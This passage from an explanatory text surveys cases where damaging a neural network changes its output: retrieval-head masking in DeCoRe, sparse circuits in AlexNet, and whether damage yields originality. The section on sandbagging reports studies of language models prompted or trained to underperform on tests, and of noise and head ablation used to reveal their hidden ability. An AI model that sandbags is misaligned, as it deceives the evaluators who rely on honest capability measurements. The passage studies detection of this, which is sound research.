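The same arithmetic works on the probabilities of words. Gema, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoRe*, started from retrieval heads, the attention heads that copy information from earlier in the text. They masked these heads in a copy of the model, which then relied more on what it had memorised. They scored each possible next token as follows:

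score = (1 + α) × log p(intact) − α × log p(masked)

This is the guidance formula with w = 1 + α. The researchers set α to the intact model's uncertainty about the next token, so the masked copy had little influence when the intact model was confident.

Suppose a document contradicts a well-known fact. In this invented example, the intact model gives the document's answer a probability of 45 percent and the memorised one 55 percent. Without its retrieval heads, the model gives them 10 and 90 percent. With α = 1, the scores correspond to 0.45² / 0.10 = 2.03 for the document's answer and 0.55² / 0.90 = 0.34 for the memorised one. Rescaling these values to sum to one gives the document's answer a probability of 86 percent.

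The table shows results for the eight-billion-weight Llama 3 model, in percent.

| Test | Intact model | With the contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions that conflict with memorised text | 65.86 | 74.14 |
| Questions about a document with an altered answer | 60.62 | 66.08 |
| Multi-step questions with documents | 69.84 | 74.47 |
| Multi-step questions from memory | 14.61 | 13.90 |
| Trivia from memory | 56.58 | 56.40 |
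| Instructions about form, such as a minimum length | 70.24 | 68.39 |

The contrast improves output when the answer is in the text, and the masked heads are the ones that retrieve it from there. When the model has to answer from memory, the contrast makes almost no difference or does slight harm. This is good evidence that the contrast strengthens a particular pathway instead of improving the model in general. The loss on instructions about form did not recur in the 70-billion-parameter version, whose score rose from 77.45 to 78.56.

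Here too, an undamaged model can sometimes serve better as the worse copy. Context-aware decoding, an earlier method, contrasts the model's output with and without the document. On the questions with altered answers, it reached 74.21 percent, compared with 66.08 percent for masking heads. But masking is more widely applicable because it also works when there is no separate document to remove.

### Networks that score higher with parts missing

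In guidance, the damaged copy is still worse than the intact model. The claim that a network is better with a part missing needs separate evidence, and some has already appeared. Removing certain heads improved translations, and later components sometimes overcorrected for an ablated head and raised the right token's logit. (The accuracy gains from targeted dropout are a different matter, since the finished network had all its units.)

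Damage can improve output on a task because training lowers the average loss over all the data, so a part can help overall but interfere with one task. Like double dissociations, these gains can also arise by chance when an experimenter tries many lesions, so the experimenter needs to confirm them on new examples.

The largest gains come from a vision network. In *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025) worked with AlexNet, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. For each category, they ranked the connections by how much they contributed to that category's output and removed the lowest-ranked. They measured how well the remaining circuit's output could replace the original output. The score rose as they removed connections, peaking at a median of 188 percent of the original score when 13.3 percent of the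 connections remained. With 5 percent left, it was typically 85 percent of the original score.

Andrade and colleagues suggest that the full network uses inhibition to settle conflicts between competing pathways. A circuit for cats might respond more strongly after losing the connections through which the dog pathway inhibits it. This is plausible, but the researchers present it as a hypothesis. Each circuit also serves only one category, and inhibition of the cat circuit may be what keeps the full network from calling a dog a cat. The result therefore does not mean that AlexNet as a whole would classify photographs better with 87 percent of its connections missing.

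### Noise that reveals a hidden ability

Damage can also raise a model's score by disrupting sandbagging, in which a model performs worse on a test than it can because it was prompted or trained to. Tice and colleagues reported in 2024 that adding random noise to the weights of a sandbagging model sometimes raised its score, while ordinary models tended to get worse. A little noise probably disrupts the pathway that hides the ability before it disrupts the ability itself.

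In later experiments, adding noise improved the output of models prompted to do badly, though not reliably. *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities* reproduced the effect on school mathematics in a small Qwen model, but only for some random draws of the noise. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, tested four larger models on four-choice questions, with five draws each.

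| Model | Accuracy when told to do badly | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.25% | 33.00% ± 2.81 |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.25% | 56.45% ± 7.77 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.25% | 45.90% ± 8.19 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.50% | 40.70% ± 19.29 |

Random guessing would score 25 percent, and Llama scored below that because it favored wrong answers. Noise that only made its choices random would have raised its score by 8.5 points without revealing any knowledge. Qwen's score is too high to come from random choices, so noise seems to have uncovered real ability in that model.

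The effect is much weaker in models trained to underperform than in models only prompted to do so. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) divided each model's best score at any noise level by its score without noise. For models trained to hide an ability, this ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where they hid it and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. For models only prompted to do badly, it was typically about 2. Taking the best of several noisy scores pushes the ratio above 1 by chance, so even the small gains in the trained models may be partly an artifact. The difference between 1.094 and 1.038 was statistically significant on average, but too inconsistent to identify which models were hiding an ability.

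Niyigaba and colleagues found even less improvement from noise in four versions of Mistral trained to hide their ability. With noise, two of them scored about 15.5 percent and the other two almost zero. The same models scored between 26.76 and 57.84 percent when they were left undamaged and shown five worked examples. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) also suggests that the intervention needs to be precise. A targeted intervention recovered 94 to 101 percent of the lost performance in eleven models trained to hide their ability, while in a coding test an intervention in a random direction recovered almost none.

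Removing selected attention heads worked better than noise in some cases. Niyigaba and colleagues compared how the heads' activity varied together when a model answered honestly and when it was prompted to do badly. They silenced the heads whose links to their usual group had weakened most. In all four prompted models, this raised scores more than silencing random heads did on average, and it lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 points. Combined with five worked examples, it raised Llama's score from 20.00 to 47.08 percent, whereas silencing random heads gave inconsistent results and often lowered the score. In the models trained to hide their ability, however, silencing the chosen heads added at most 1.35 points to what other methods achieved.

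At most, these gains restore the ability a model had before someone told or trained it to do badly. They are also weak evidence of how damage affects ordinary models, which aren't holding back in this way.

### Does damage make output more original?

Forcing a network off its usual pathway can produce unusual output, including invented words and wrong names for familiar objects, but unusual output is original only if it is also good. Damage often has the opposite effect, making text vaguer, more formulaic and more repetitive.

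None of the experiments described here measured both novelty and quality in a damaged network and its intact original, so none supports the claim. The nearest evidence comes from Karras and colleagues, who found that guidance by a weaker model improved images without making them less varied. In one example, classifier-free guidance turned an unusual palace into a more idealised one, while guidance by the weaker model kept a wider range of compositions. But the intact model already had this variety, and the weaker model was smaller and less trained, not damaged. FID also doesn't measure originality. Scores are better when images resemble real photographs, so a set of novel images would probably score worse.

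A fair test would also have to rule out randomness. Suppose an intact language model gives three possible next words probabilities of 80, 15 and 5 percent, and damage changes these to 51, 29 and 20 percent. The damaged model will choose unusual words more often. But so will the intact model if its temperature is raised, which evens out the probabilities before the model picks a word. At a temperature of 3, its probabilities also become 51, 29 and 20 percent. Damage would count as a source of originality only if judges who did not know which model had written each text found the damaged model's work more novel than the intact model's at the same level of quality, whatever the temperature.
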